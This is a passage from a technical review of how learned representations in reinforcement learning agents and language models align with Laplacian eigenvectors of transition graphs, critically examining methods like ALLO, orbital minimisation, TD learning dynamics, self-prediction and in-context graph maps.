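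In GridMaze-32 and GridRoom-64, by contrast, the eigenvalues are all far below the cut-off, but the gaps between them are as small as 0.0001, so a rotation adds almost nothing to the weighted objective. ALLO also sorts its outputs at a rate that depends on the gaps, but it scored 0.99 in both grids. The stability theorem does not explain why ALLO performs so much better with such small gaps.

Both methods fall to about 0.84 in the symmetric room, GridRoomSym-4. The scores are almost the same with pixels as input, 0.843 and 0.841, so the difficulty does not come from the input. The likely cause is four nearly equal eigenvalues, as explained in the previous section.

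Elsewhere, using pixels as input made a large difference. With the settings from the coordinate experiments, ALLO recovered the eigenvectors in only six of 12 grids. Its mean score in GridMaze-32 was 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.31 between seeds because some networks learned well and others collapsed to a constant output. ALLO's advantage over the weighted objective remained significant in seven grids.

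Gomez and colleagues also removed ALLO's components one at a time in GridMaze-19. The networks reached the true eigenvectors only if the barrier coefficient b grew during training. Stop-gradients helped most when b stayed fixed. Leaving out the dual variables did not reduce the cosine similarity, so in this grid they were useful only for estimating eigenvalues.

Those estimates were consistently better than the older method's, but they have a systematic error. The smallest eigenvalues come out too high, and the rest are too low in every grid. In GridMaze-7, the second eigenvalue came out as 0.1325 instead of 0.1833. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.0006, so averaging more runs would not correct this error.

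### Choosing settings without the answer

Gomez and colleagues mainly criticize the earlier objectives for the circular tuning described in the first section. Researchers chose settings such as b by comparing the outputs with the true eigenvectors, which nobody knows in a large environment. Since the best b differs between environments, a score of 0.99 in a small maze shows only that some setting works there.

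ALLO reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On the first three grids, its accuracy depended little on the initial b. But Gomez and colleagues chose the rate at which b grows, 0.01, by comparing results with the known eigenvectors of those same grids. They used this rate on all 12 grids, which is a fair test of whether a setting transfers. It transferred well with coordinate inputs but often failed to with pixels. They suspect that the unchanged settings caused the collapses. If so, fixing the collapses would again require a way to choose settings.

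Their claim that the older objective is impossible to tune without the solution is too strong. A researcher can see that eight outputs besides the first are flat without knowing the correct outputs. A more general check is to make each run's outputs orthonormal, starting from the first, and then calculate their weighted ripple from a fresh sample of moves. If the eigenvalues are distinct, only the true eigenvectors reach the minimum, so the run with the lowest value is the best candidate. However, the minimum itself is unknown, and sampling noise can hide the increase caused by rotating eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues. The check would still have exposed the failures in GridMaze-7 and GridMaze-9.

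### An objective without a penalty weight

Ryu and colleagues avoid choosing b by using an objective that has no penalty. Computational chemists devised this approach, the orbital minimisation method, in the 1990s to calculate the lowest-energy states of electrons. It looks for the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of a matrix A that has no negative ones. For a symmetric P, A = I + P is suitable, since the eigenvalues of P are never below −1. The smoothest eigenvectors of L are the top eigenvectors of A. The loss is

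−2 Tr(B) + Tr(CB)

where C = E[f(s)f(s)ᵀ] and B = E[f(s)(Af)(s)ᵀ]. The value of Af at s is f(s) plus the expected value of f one step later, so a program can estimate both matrices from the outputs before and after each move.

The case of a single output shows why no penalty is needed. If the output is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, scaled by a, the loss is μ(a⁴ − 2a²). For any positive μ, this is lowest at a = 1, where it equals −μ. The correct length therefore does not depend on the eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalue gives the lowest loss. Penalizing non-orthonormal outputs would only add a multiple of I to A, which does not change the solution.

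If μ were negative, the loss would fall without limit as the output grew. Ryu and colleagues found that training became unstable on a quantum mechanics problem, and they suspect that sampling noise had made some small eigenvalues look negative.

On its own, this loss also determines only the subspace. Ryu and colleagues recover the eigenvectors in order by nesting the loss, either jointly or sequentially. Joint nesting adds up the losses for the first output, the first two, and so on, as Wang and colleagues do with their usual weights. Sequential nesting uses stop-gradients, as ALLO does. The solution is unique up to sign if the eigenvalues are distinct.

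They compared both versions with ALLO on Gomez and colleagues' grids, again with a million random moves, coordinates as input and 11 outputs. They ran nested orbital minimisation four times and ALLO ten times, with b and its growth rate set as Gomez and colleagues recommend. The methods were about equally accurate, but nested orbital minimisation had no penalty settings to tune. That makes it the better answer to the circularity, at least in gridworlds, though occasional failures such as the collapses with pixels might not show up in only four runs.

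The difficult cases were GridMaze-26, GridMaze-32, GridRoom-32 and GridRoom-64, the grids with very small eigenvalue gaps. The gaps cannot fully explain the difficulty, because ALLO had scored at least 0.99 on all four grids in Gomez and colleagues' own experiments. Differences in training length or details may explain the rest.

### Many graphs at once

All these methods train a new network for each environment. *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (Haluška, Solinas and colleagues, 2026) extended ALLO to families of graphs with the same nodes but different links. An encoder network summarises a sample of a graph's links as a list of numbers. A second network takes this summary and a node as input and outputs the node's Laplacian representation. Since each graph has its own eigenvalues, a third network predicts the dual variables from the summary. During training, the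 encoder receives half of the sampled links and the loss is calculated on the other half, which discourages the encoder from memorising its input.

The trained model can produce representations for graphs outside its training set. Haluška and colleagues judged these representations by whether linked nodes lie closer together than unlinked ones. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair is closer together than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over three seeds. Scale-free graphs have a few hubs with many links.

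| Family | 10 nodes | 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 0.993 | 0.953 |
| Scale-free graphs | 0.980 | 0.847 |

These scores are not comparable with the cosines above. Rotating the outputs leaves all distances unchanged, so a model could score 0.993 without getting any eigenvector right. Even the exact eigenvectors do not place every linked pair closer than every unlinked pair. Haluška and colleagues attribute the drop at 20 nodes largely to less accurate learning. Scoring the exact eigenvectors the same way would show how much of the drop comes from the target itself, and computing them for a 20-node graph takes a fraction of a second.

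Recovering the links themselves was harder. Another network learned a distance threshold for each node, which the model used to predict links. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links found, was 0.92 for trees with 10 nodes and 0.45 for trees with 20.

A family of graphs can also include members for which ALLO's theorem does not hold. For example, a tree with one central node and nine leaves has eight equal eigenvalues, so there is no single correct set of eigenvectors for the model to learn.

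### Conditions that make the task easier

Several conditions make the gridworld tests with known answers easier. The agent moves uniformly at random, so P is symmetric and stays fixed throughout training. The agent also starts each episode in a random state, and in most tests the network receives the state's two coordinates, which identify it completely.

Data are plentiful too. Wang and colleagues' GridRoom has 271 states and four actions, so 100,000 moves cover each state-action pair about 92 times on average. The moves are deterministic, so observing each pair once would be enough to construct P and compute the eigenvectors exactly. The tests show whether an objective has the right solution and whether a network can reach it, but not whether the network could do so with the sparse experience available in a large environment.

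Random starts matter most in large mazes. The second eigenvalue of GridMaze-32 is below 0.00005, so the expected value of u2 takes more than 13,000 random steps to halve. An agent that always began at one end would rarely record a move at the other, so no objective could recover u2 from its data.

An agent learning a task usually has to start where the task starts. Its policy also changes as it learns, which changes the eigenvectors of its own transitions.

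## Agreement that arises from learning to predict values

Temporal-difference learning can push a network towards eigenvectors even though it only trains the network to predict returns, because each update moves a state's estimate towards the estimate for the next state and so spreads errors along the transitions in P. The number of eigenvectors the network learns depends mainly on how many different rewards it has to predict.

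### Smooth errors fade last

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, treat learning as a continuous flow. If the agent stores one value per state and updates all states equally often, its estimate V changes as

dV/dt = R + γPV − V

The error, which is the estimate minus the true value function, shrinks as exp(−(1 − γλ)t) along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the rates for u1 to u4 are 0.10, 0.36, 1 and 1.64. At t = 10, the error has shrunk to 37% of its initial size along u1, 2.6% along u2, and less than 0.01% along u3 and u4. If the agent learns K such tables from different random starting values, their errors come to span the K smoothest eigenvectors. This happens even in an environment without reward.

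Monte Carlo learning uses complete observed returns as targets, while bootstrapping uses the agent's current estimates. Under Monte Carlo learning, the error shrinks at the same rate in every direction and keeps its original shape, so the smoothing comes from bootstrapping.

Lyle and Rowland's theorem assumes that no two eigenvalues of P have the same absolute value, which excludes the corridor, where u2 and u4 have eigenvalues 0.707 and −0.707. This assumption is stricter than necessary. The rates in their proof depend on each eigenvalue's sign as well as its size, so u4 fades before u2 and the proof still works for the corridor.

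### One reward

In a network, the last hidden layer gives each state K numbers, called features, and a linear readout w combines them into a value. If Φ is the table of features, then V = Φw. Training changes both, and the features change as

dΦ/dt = α(R + γPΦw − Φw)wᵀ

where α is the learning rate. The expression in brackets is a single function over the states, so at any moment every feature changes by a multiple of the same function. Once the value predictions are right, that function is zero and the features stop changing, whatever else they contain. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, repeat a simple example: a single feature equal to the value function, with a weight of 1, has no prediction error but is specific to one reward. If rewards are rare, the agent can even predict values near zero by shrinking w, which nearly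 freezes the features at their random starting values.

A single value function can still resemble an eigenvector. With a reward in state 4 of the corridor and γ = 0.9, the value function minus its mean has a cosine of 0.96 with u2. With a reward at each end, the value function minus its mean is proportional to u3 and has a cosine of 0 with u2. A network that learned only the value function would therefore seem to represent the order of the states in the first task but not in the second, although the corridor is the same.

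### Many rewards

Designers often add auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that the network makes from the same features. Each prediction has its own linear readout, called a head. Lyle and Rowland study the limit of infinitely many heads whose random weights stay fixed during training. Together, the heads push equally on every combination of features, so each feature evolves like a table of values. Without reward,

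Φₜ = exp(−t(I − γP))Φ₀

and the features approach the subspace of the K smoothest eigenvectors. They also shrink to zero. The subspace distance ignores length, so it would be almost perfect for a layer whose outputs had all but vanished.

If every head predicts the same nonzero reward, the features can end up as random multiples of one value function. The eigenvectors then appear only in the difference between the features and their final values, so a researcher who examines the finished network would not see them.

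Giving each head its own random reward avoids both problems. Each feature then becomes the value function of a random reward, and it is weighted towards smooth eigenvectors because the SR magnifies them. In the corridor, u2 accounts for 85% of a feature's expected squared length, u3 for 11% and u4 for 4%, excluding the constant component. A finite set of these features still does not span the smoothest eigenvectors exactly.

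Lyle and Rowland simulated these equations in a four-room grid with 105 states, ten features and no reward. With 20 or 200 fixed heads, the features converged to smooth eigenvectors. With one fixed head, they changed little from their initial values. When the heads were trained too, a feature at first resembled a smooth eigenvector but later converged to the most jagged eigenvector, which has the most negative eigenvalue.

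Lyle and Rowland leave this drift unexplained. It can't happen with one feature and one head, because under the equation for Φ the feature follows the same path as it would with a fixed head, but at a speed that depends on w². The cause must be either the interaction of several features and heads or an error in the numerical solution.

Tang and Munos replace the fixed heads with a readout that always refits itself to the current features. Under this assumption, the features keep their lengths and the angles between them, so they cannot collapse. Let R now have one column for each reward. If P is symmetric and RRᵀ = I, training never lowers

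Tr(Φᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹Φ)

Orthonormal features maximise this trace when they span the smoothest eigenvectors. Many independent random rewards satisfy the condition on R approximately, up to a constant factor.

They tested this in 100 random environments with 30 states and two features. With eight random rewards, the median trace exceeded 0.8, where the maximum is 1 for a symmetric P. They report in the text that eight rewards suffice, but in a figure caption that four do. The trace gives most of its weight to the constant eigenvector, so in the corridor with γ = 0.9, the pair u1 and u4 would score 0.83 without containing any of u2. The experiment shows that more rewards help, but a trace of 0.8 doesn't establish that the features capture the second eigenvector.

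### Bootstrapped and Monte Carlo targets

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a refitted readout and study which sets of d features training can converge to. In their main case, each state has its own reward function, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so the network predicts the SR. All states are weighted equally.

With bootstrapped targets, the features stop changing only if P maps their subspace into itself. Otherwise the targets, which the network builds from the features of the next state, would include a component that the current features cannot represent. Any set of d eigenvectors of P meets this condition, including the most jagged ones, but Le Lan and colleagues prove that the jagged choices are unstable when P has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors.

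The reason is easiest to see for a symmetric P. Suppose one feature equals an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ and contains a small trace ε of another, with eigenvalue λⱼ, that the features do not yet include. Then, up to a constant factor,

dε/dt = γ(λⱼ − λᵢ)ε/(1 − γλᵢ)²

The trace grows if the other eigenvector is smoother and decays if it is more jagged. As with ALLO, small eigenvalue gaps make this sorting slow. The theorem does not prove that training always reaches the smoothest subspace, but Le Lan and colleagues describe it as a step towards such a proof.

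With Monte Carlo targets, the network approximates a fixed table, the SR. The best d-dimensional approximation in squared error uses the SR's top d left singular vectors, which are eigenvectors of the product of the SR and its transpose. When P is symmetric, these span the same subspace as the smoothest eigenvectors, so both kinds of training have the same solution.

Bootstrapped and Monte Carlo training lead to different solutions in the right-leaning corridor. With one feature and γ = 0.9, bootstrapped training leads to the constant vector, while Monte Carlo training leads to (0.41, 0.46, 0.53, 0.58). With two features, the subspace distance between the two solutions is 0.04 and the largest principal angle is about 16 degrees. A perfectly trained Monte Carlo network would therefore not score perfectly against the eigenvectors of P.

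Some environments have no such resting point. Le Lan and colleagues give the example of a ring of three states in which the agent always moves in the same direction. P preserves no two-dimensional subspace that contains the constant vector, so two bootstrapped features rotate indefinitely. Averaged over random rewards, all the subspaces they pass through are equally good for learning a value function by temporal differences.

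To test the theory, they ran gradient descent with known transitions on 30 random 50-state environments, using three features and 100,000 steps. Bootstrapped training recovered the leading invariant subspace, and Monte Carlo training recovered the leading singular vectors. On symmetric matrices, both methods converged to the same subspace. They report the normalised subspace distances only as curves.

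One reward per state is impractical in a large environment, so Le Lan and colleagues also bound the error from using T random rewards with Monte Carlo targets. One part of their bound is

√(d/(T − d − 1)) × σ_{d+1}/σ_d

where the σ are the singular values of the SR in decreasing order. In the open 15 × 16 room with d = 3 and γ = 0.9, this part alone falls below 0.1 only with about 260 rewards, more than the room's 240 states. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the calculation shows how weak the guarantee becomes when neighbouring eigenvalues are close.

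They then measured how the distribution of rewards affected the learned subspace in a four-room grid, using five features, 500,000 training steps and 30 seeds. Bootstrapped training came closest to the predicted subspace with orthogonal rewards, provided there were enough of them. Plain Gaussian rewards gave the largest distance from it at every number of tasks.

It is debatable whether this alignment is emergent. A network that predicts values for one reward per state through a narrow layer is compressing the SR, and for a symmetric P the smoothest eigenvectors give the best compression. Training on random rewards optimizes a noisy version of the same objective. The eigenvectors do not appear in the loss, but the designer has chosen tasks whose joint solution contains them.

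### Proto-value networks

*Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves et al., 2023) applies this idea to Atari games, where an agent almost never sees the same state twice. It replaces single states with random sets of states. Each task gives a reward of 1 inside its set and 0 outside, and the network predicts the return under a uniformly random policy. These predictions are samples of the successor measure, which extends the SR from single states to sets.

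They prove that features minimising the Monte Carlo loss over such tasks span the top left singular vectors of the successor measure. For a small environment with a symmetric P, they also prove that using all sets of a given size gives the eigenvectors of P. This is because any two states appear together in equally many sets, so the rewards, summed over all sets, weight every direction equally except the constant one. In the corridor with sets of two states, this doubles the squared SR eigenvalues of u2, u3 and u4 and multiplies that of u1 by six, which leaves their order unchanged.

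The Atari networks depart from this theory in two ways. Farebrother and colleagues trained them with temporal-difference learning, while the theorem covers Monte Carlo targets. They also defined the sets with random neural networks, which tend to put similar images in the same set, so some pairs of states appear together more often than others. Hash functions, which assign images to sets regardless of appearance, are closer to the conditions of the proof but performed much worse. The method's success therefore seems to depend a good deal on visual similarity as well as on the transitions.

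They trained the network on recorded play without using the game's rewards, then froze it and trained only a linear layer on top, for 3.75 million agent steps. Across 46 games, the features outperformed four alternatives, including random features and imitation of the recorded play, on every aggregate measure. The table compares some scores with those of DQN, a standard agent from 2015, after 50 million steps.

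| Game | Proto-value network | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 15,401 | 2,953 |
| Beam Rider | 8,646 | 4,570 |
| Boxing | 87 | 75 |
| Alien | 1,043 | 1,932 |
| Amidar | 64 | 894 |
| Atlantis | 12,760 | 645,495 |

This was a good result in 2023 for features learned without reward, though results were mixed across games. It is weak evidence that the features align with a predicted subspace, because Farebrother and colleagues did not measure the distance to one. They plotted the features along single episodes and found that successive states lie close together, but this could be because successive video frames look alike.

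The best number of tasks was also surprisingly small, given that the theory requires at least as many independent predictions as features to determine all the features. A network of twice the standard width did best with 10 tasks, and one of eight times the standard width did best with 50 to 100.

### What the theorems assume

All these results assume a fixed policy, a linear readout and features that can change in one state without changing in any other, but their other assumptions differ.

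| Result | Targets | Rewards | Readout | Transitions | Predicted subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyle and Rowland | bootstrapped | none, infinitely many heads | random and fixed | real, distinct eigenvalues | smoothest eigenvectors of P |
| Tang and Munos | bootstrapped | RRᵀ = I | always refitted | symmetric | one that P preserves |
| Le Lan and colleagues | bootstrapped | one per state | always refitted | real eigenvalues, full set of eigenvectors | smoothest eigenvectors of P, others unstable |
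| Le Lan and colleagues | Monte Carlo | one per state | best fit | any | top left singular vectors of the SR |
| Farebrother and colleagues | Monte Carlo | random sets | best fit | any | top left singular vectors of the successor measure |

A neural network violates the assumption about features, since changing its weights to correct one state also changes its output in similar-looking states. Assuming a refitted readout is also unrealistic. When Tang and Munos raised the readout's learning rate in an Atari agent to bring it closer to their theory, performance usually got worse.

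### Agents trained on reward alone

An ordinary agent predicts one reward while its policy keeps changing. To study the effect of the changing policy, Lyle and Rowland computed the SR's top singular vectors for one policy in a 30-state chain and tested how well these could express the value functions of other policies. The fit worsened as the policies grew further apart in the sequence of improvements. Lyle (2022) adds in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that networks can lose their ability to fit new targets during reinforcement learning, so their features may not keep up with the policy.

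Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bring the theory closer to real networks in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*. They analyse a network with one hidden layer of finite width that takes a single gradient step before its targets change. In their constructed environments, the expected value one step later is always a constant plus a quadratic function of the observation. They prove that a single informative update moves the hidden layer towards this quadratic function. Training the whole network produces a response to the function 2(d + 1) times as large as training the readout alone, where d is the number of observed coordinates. The network picks up structure from the transitions, but the transitions in these environments change at each time step, so there is no single P whose eigenvectors it could match.

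Few studies measure the features of deep agents trained on reward alone, and no known study from 2025 or 2026 compares those features with exact eigenvectors. The closest is *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which measures how much information the features of the actor (the network that chooses actions) and the critic (the network that predicts values) each carry about the value function, the environment's dynamics and the identity of the training level. The transitions between states as the features represent them often differ markedly from those in the original environment. This gives some reason to doubt that reward alone produces the full set of smooth eigenvectors, but the paper does not test whether the features align with them.

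Such a test would take little compute in a gridworld. A researcher could train an agent on one reward, compute the eigenvectors for both the random walk and the agent's final policy, and regress each eigenvector on the hidden layer. The comparison needs both an untrained network and the value function as baselines, because the value function alone explains 92% of the variance in u2 in the corridor with one reward. Repeating the test with the reward in different places would show whether the hidden layer also represents the other eigenvectors.

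## Agreement that arises from predicting the next state or token

A network can also learn about transitions without reward by predicting what comes next. An agent can predict its own representation of the next state, and a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Both kinds of training can produce the eigenvectors, even though neither objective includes them. The theory also predicts that some of these eigenvectors will be jagged.

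### Why self-prediction need not collapse

In self-predictive learning, a network gives each state s a list of k features, φ(s), and a second component predicts the features of the next state s′. If the predictor is a k × k matrix M, the loss is

E‖Mᵀφ(s) − φ(s′)‖²

A network could bring the prediction error to zero by giving every state the same features. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, show that two design choices prevent this. The first is a stop-gradient on the target φ(s′). The second is to refit M much faster than the features change, so that M is always the best linear predictor.

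The errors of a best linear predictor are uncorrelated with its inputs, which here are the current features. Each feature's update is a weighted sum of these errors, so each feature moves at right angles to all the features, including itself. The features therefore keep their lengths and the angles between them, as with Tang and Munos's refitted readout, and cannot merge.

This guarantee doesn't stop an individual feature from becoming constant across states. As *R2R2* (2026) notes, every transition matrix has an eigenvalue of 1, so one dimension of the representation tends to converge to the constant eigenvector u1.

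### The largest eigenvalues, positive or negative

Suppose the features start out orthonormal and all states are equally common. If Φ is the table of features, then up to a constant factor

M = ΦᵀPΦ and dΦ/dt = (I − ΦΦᵀ)PΦMᵀ

The factor I − ΦΦᵀ removes whatever the features already express. Tang and colleagues prove that training never lowers Tr(MᵀM) when P is symmetric. If the features are eigenvectors of P, this trace is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. Training therefore resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

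Squaring removes the sign, so the trace is highest for the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and these need not be the smoothest. A function that reverses its sign at every step is as easy to predict as one that stays the same. In the corridor, u2 and u4 have eigenvalues 0.71 and −0.71, so the predictor multiplies u2 by 0.71 and u4 by −0.71 and predicts both equally well. If one feature is u1 and the other starts as a random mixture of the rest, the second ends at whichever of u2 and u4 had the larger share at the start, and each is equally likely.

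Larger rooms have the same problem. In the open 15 × 16 room, the most jagged eigenvector has an eigenvalue of −0.979, which has the same absolute value as the eigenvalue of the fourth smoothest. The best ten features for self-prediction include two or three jagged eigenvectors, so even a perfectly trained network would have a normalised subspace distance of 0.2 or 0.3 from the ten smoothest eigenvectors.

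Tang and colleagues include the absolute value in their theorem and consider it desirable, because these eigenvectors retain the most information about a single step. Their example shows how strongly a jagged eigenvector can attract a feature. An agent in one of two states switches with probability 0.9, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8, and the second eigenvector is the jagged one. They write that a single feature starting near the second eigenvector ends up at a mixture of the two. That contradicts their theorem, because the trace would fall from about 0.64 near the second eigenvector to 0 at the mixture. Under their equation, the feature moves to the second eigenvector and stays there, as it would from about 46% of random starting points.

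Changing the prediction target would correct the order of the features. Tang and colleagues point out that predicting n steps ahead replaces P with Pⁿ. If the agent instead predicts a state a random number of steps ahead, with the probability falling by a factor of γ for each extra step, the matrix becomes (1 − γ) times the SR. Its eigenvalues are all positive, so the best features are again the smoothest.

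### How well the theory holds up

Tang and colleagues simulated the equations for two features in 100 random environments with 20 states. The trace rose steadily when transitions were symmetric. When they were asymmetric, it sometimes fell along the way and did not always reach the maximum, though it usually ended far above its starting value. As in Tang and Munos's experiment, the constant eigenvector u1 inflates the trace, because pairing it with a useless second feature is enough to reach at least half of the maximum.

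In tests, the features stayed nearly orthogonal with both design choices in place, but began to collapse when gradients flowed through the target or when noise corrupted the predictor. Large learning rates also caused partial collapse.

For asymmetric transitions, they proposed learning two representations, one that predicts forwards and one backwards. In theory, these move towards the singular vectors of P. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, the two-way version performed about as well overall as a one-way version, with large gains on some tasks and losses on others.

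In practical systems, the predictor usually also receives the agent's action as input. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case with one predictor per action. They assume that the policy is uniform and that the actions' transition matrices are symmetric and share the same eigenvectors. Training a single predictor then ranks each eigenvector by the square of its average eigenvalue over the actions, while training separate predictors ranks it by the average of its squared eigenvalues. The difference is the variance of the eigenvalue across actions, so separate predictors favour features that distinguish the actions.

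In an environment of four rooms arranged in a square, using one predictor per action instead of a single predictor changes which functions the objective favors. One action takes the agent to the room beside it, and the other takes it to the room above or below. The function that separates left from right has an eigenvalue of −1 under the first action and 1 under the second. These average to 0, so with a single predictor the objective gives this function no credit and favors the checkerboard pattern, whose eigenvalue is −1 under both actions. With one predictor per action, all four eigenvectors score 1, so the left-right function is no longer at a disadvantage, but the objective doesn't favor smooth functions over others.

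The assumptions are strong and fail even in the corridor, where moving right leads from state 1 to state 2 but never from state 2 to state 1. Khetarpal and colleagues still found that agents with action-conditional prediction did better overall in small grid environments and classic control tasks.

Deep RL agents often use prediction as an auxiliary task alongside reward learning. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) found that prediction improved and stabilised learning, particularly in networks with limited resources. In some settings, predicting further ahead made the representation more useful for transfer. This fits the theory, since the smoothest eigenvectors dominate long-range prediction. But an agent's performance can improve regardless of which eigenvectors its features contain, so testing the theory requires comparing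 the features with the exact eigenvectors.

### Language models that read random walks

The most direct comparison comes from language models. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid and generated a text by walking randomly from word to word. They gave the text to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, without training it further. They also used a ring of 10 words, from which they gave the model random neighbouring pairs, and a hexagonal lattice of 30 words.

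They averaged the model's internal activations for each word over the most recent 50 tokens and applied PCA to the averages. After enough text, plotting the averages on the first two principal components produced a recognisable map of the graph. The table gives the cosine similarities between these components and the first two informative eigenvectors.

| Graph | First component and u2 | Second component and u3 |
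|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

On the grid and the ring, u2 and u3 have the same eigenvalue, so the high cosines depend on which pair of eigenvectors Park and colleagues chose. The lower scores on the lattice may also reflect a rotation. Rotating a correct pair by 41 degrees would give two cosines of 0.75, close to the reported values. Computing the subspace distance for each pair would show whether rotation explains the scores. The ring's score also benefits from selection, because it comes from an earlier layer chosen because the ring was visible there.

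The match can also appear outside the first two components. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, the first two components kept the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

Park and colleagues then tracked the Dirichlet energy, which sums the squared differences between the activations of neighbouring nodes in the graph. It reached its minimum shortly before the model began to predict valid next words much more accurately. They therefore suggested that the model first works out the structure of the graph, through something like energy minimisation, and then uses it to predict.

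Park and colleagues tested whether the components affect the model's predictions by changing a word's first two components to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time on the grid, compared with 17% without the change. On the ring, the figures were 61% and 20%, and on the lattice 30% and 7%. The components therefore affect the predictions but, as the researchers acknowledge, do not fully explain them.

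### Averaging over neighbours

A reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, gives a simpler explanation for the grid. Language models contain attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Previous-token heads copy information about the preceding token. Induction heads use that information to find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what came next. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model can predict "bird" after the next "apple", which is always a valid step in a random walk.

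The reply tested this on the same model by switching off heads. Accuracy here is the total probability the model gives to valid next words.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | visible |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |
| 32 other heads, chosen at random | about 0.85 | – |

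Switching off the induction heads removed much of the accuracy but left the map intact, so the map alone is not enough for good predictions. The reply attributes the map to the previous-token heads. They add some information about the preceding word to each word's activation, and the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's activation is therefore a mixture of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. To test this, the reply gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers, then added the average of the neighbours' vectors to each word's vector once. PCA then showed a clear grid.

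Linear algebra explains why one round of averaging is enough. If E is the table of random vectors, the mixed table is (I + P)E, where P is the random walk. Random vectors with so many entries are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so E favours no direction. For a symmetric P, the principal components are therefore the eigenvectors of P, and each one's variance is proportional to (1 + λ)². For the corridor this gives:

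| Eigenvector | λ | Own vector plus neighbours, (1 + λ)² | Neighbours only, λ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| u2 | 0.71 | 2.91 | 0.50 |
| u3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | −0.71 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

PCA subtracts the mean, which removes u1 and leaves u2 as the strongest component. The average must include the word's own vector, because averaging only the neighbours brings back the tie between u2 and u4 that affects self-prediction.

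P is not symmetric for the 4 × 4 grid of words, because words at the edge have fewer neighbours, but the calculation can still be done directly. After random vectors are averaged once with their neighbours, the first component that varies from left to right has a cosine of about 0.99 with the corresponding Laplacian eigenvector. The language model's activations scored 0.95, so a high cosine in this task is not evidence of anything more sophisticated than averaging.

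Park and colleagues' intervention doesn't rule out this explanation. In a mixed vector, the first two components also encode part of the word's identity, so changing them both moves the activation on the map and makes it more like the other word's activation.

The reply acknowledges that averaging doesn't explain why the map appears so late, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text. A shortage of examples can't explain the delay either, because Park and colleagues used as many texts at once as there were words. On the grid, this gives about 50 occurrences of each word even in the first 50 tokens of each text. Real heads also transform the information they copy, and the model has many layers of them, so the full process must be more complicated than a single average.

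In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the map for anything else. They reproduced the effect in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, with lines and grids of 16 or 25 words. They measured Dirichlet energy and the correlation between activation distances and graph distances.

All four models reliably predicted valid next words when they continued the walk directly. They did poorly when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although the map in their activations was about as good in both cases.

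In a second task, the models had to infer a rule from examples, such as mapping each word to the one two cells below it. The best accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was about 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so much of the difficulty was in using the map rather than finding the rule. The map was also less distinct in the activations for the examples than for the walk.

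### Graphs stored in a network's weights

In these experiments the graph was in the text. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained networks to memorise a graph in their weights. The networks saw one node at a time and learned to predict a neighbour. They learned similar vectors for nodes near each other in the graph, although they could have done the task with a lookup table that gives each node an arbitrary vector and stores the links separately.

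The main test graph was a star with many separate paths from a central node. Even in networks trained only on individual links, the vector for the end of a path was more similar to the vector for the first node of that path than to those for the first nodes of other paths, though the networks had never seen the two nodes together. When the networks also learned from 75% of the paths to name the first node on the way to a path's end, they reached up to 100% accuracy on the remaining paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Networks with frozen random vectors failed at this kind of task, which suggests that the geometry of the learned vectors was useful here.

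Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared the vectors with eigenvectors in a much simpler model on small graphs. The model scores each possible next node by the inner product of that node's vector and the current node's. They gave it 100 dimensions, more than there were nodes, and did not penalise large weights. They measured how much of each eigenvector the learned vectors contained. Only a few of the smoothest eigenvectors remained after training, and on the ring and the grid the model used just two dimensions. Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, learned similar but less orderly maps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer learns the same eigenvectors mixed with some lookup memory.

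The task does not obviously force this result. In the deeper networks, a lookup table fitted the same data, took up about as much space and formed within two training steps on small graphs, while the geometry took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open why the networks learn the geometry instead of the lookup table.

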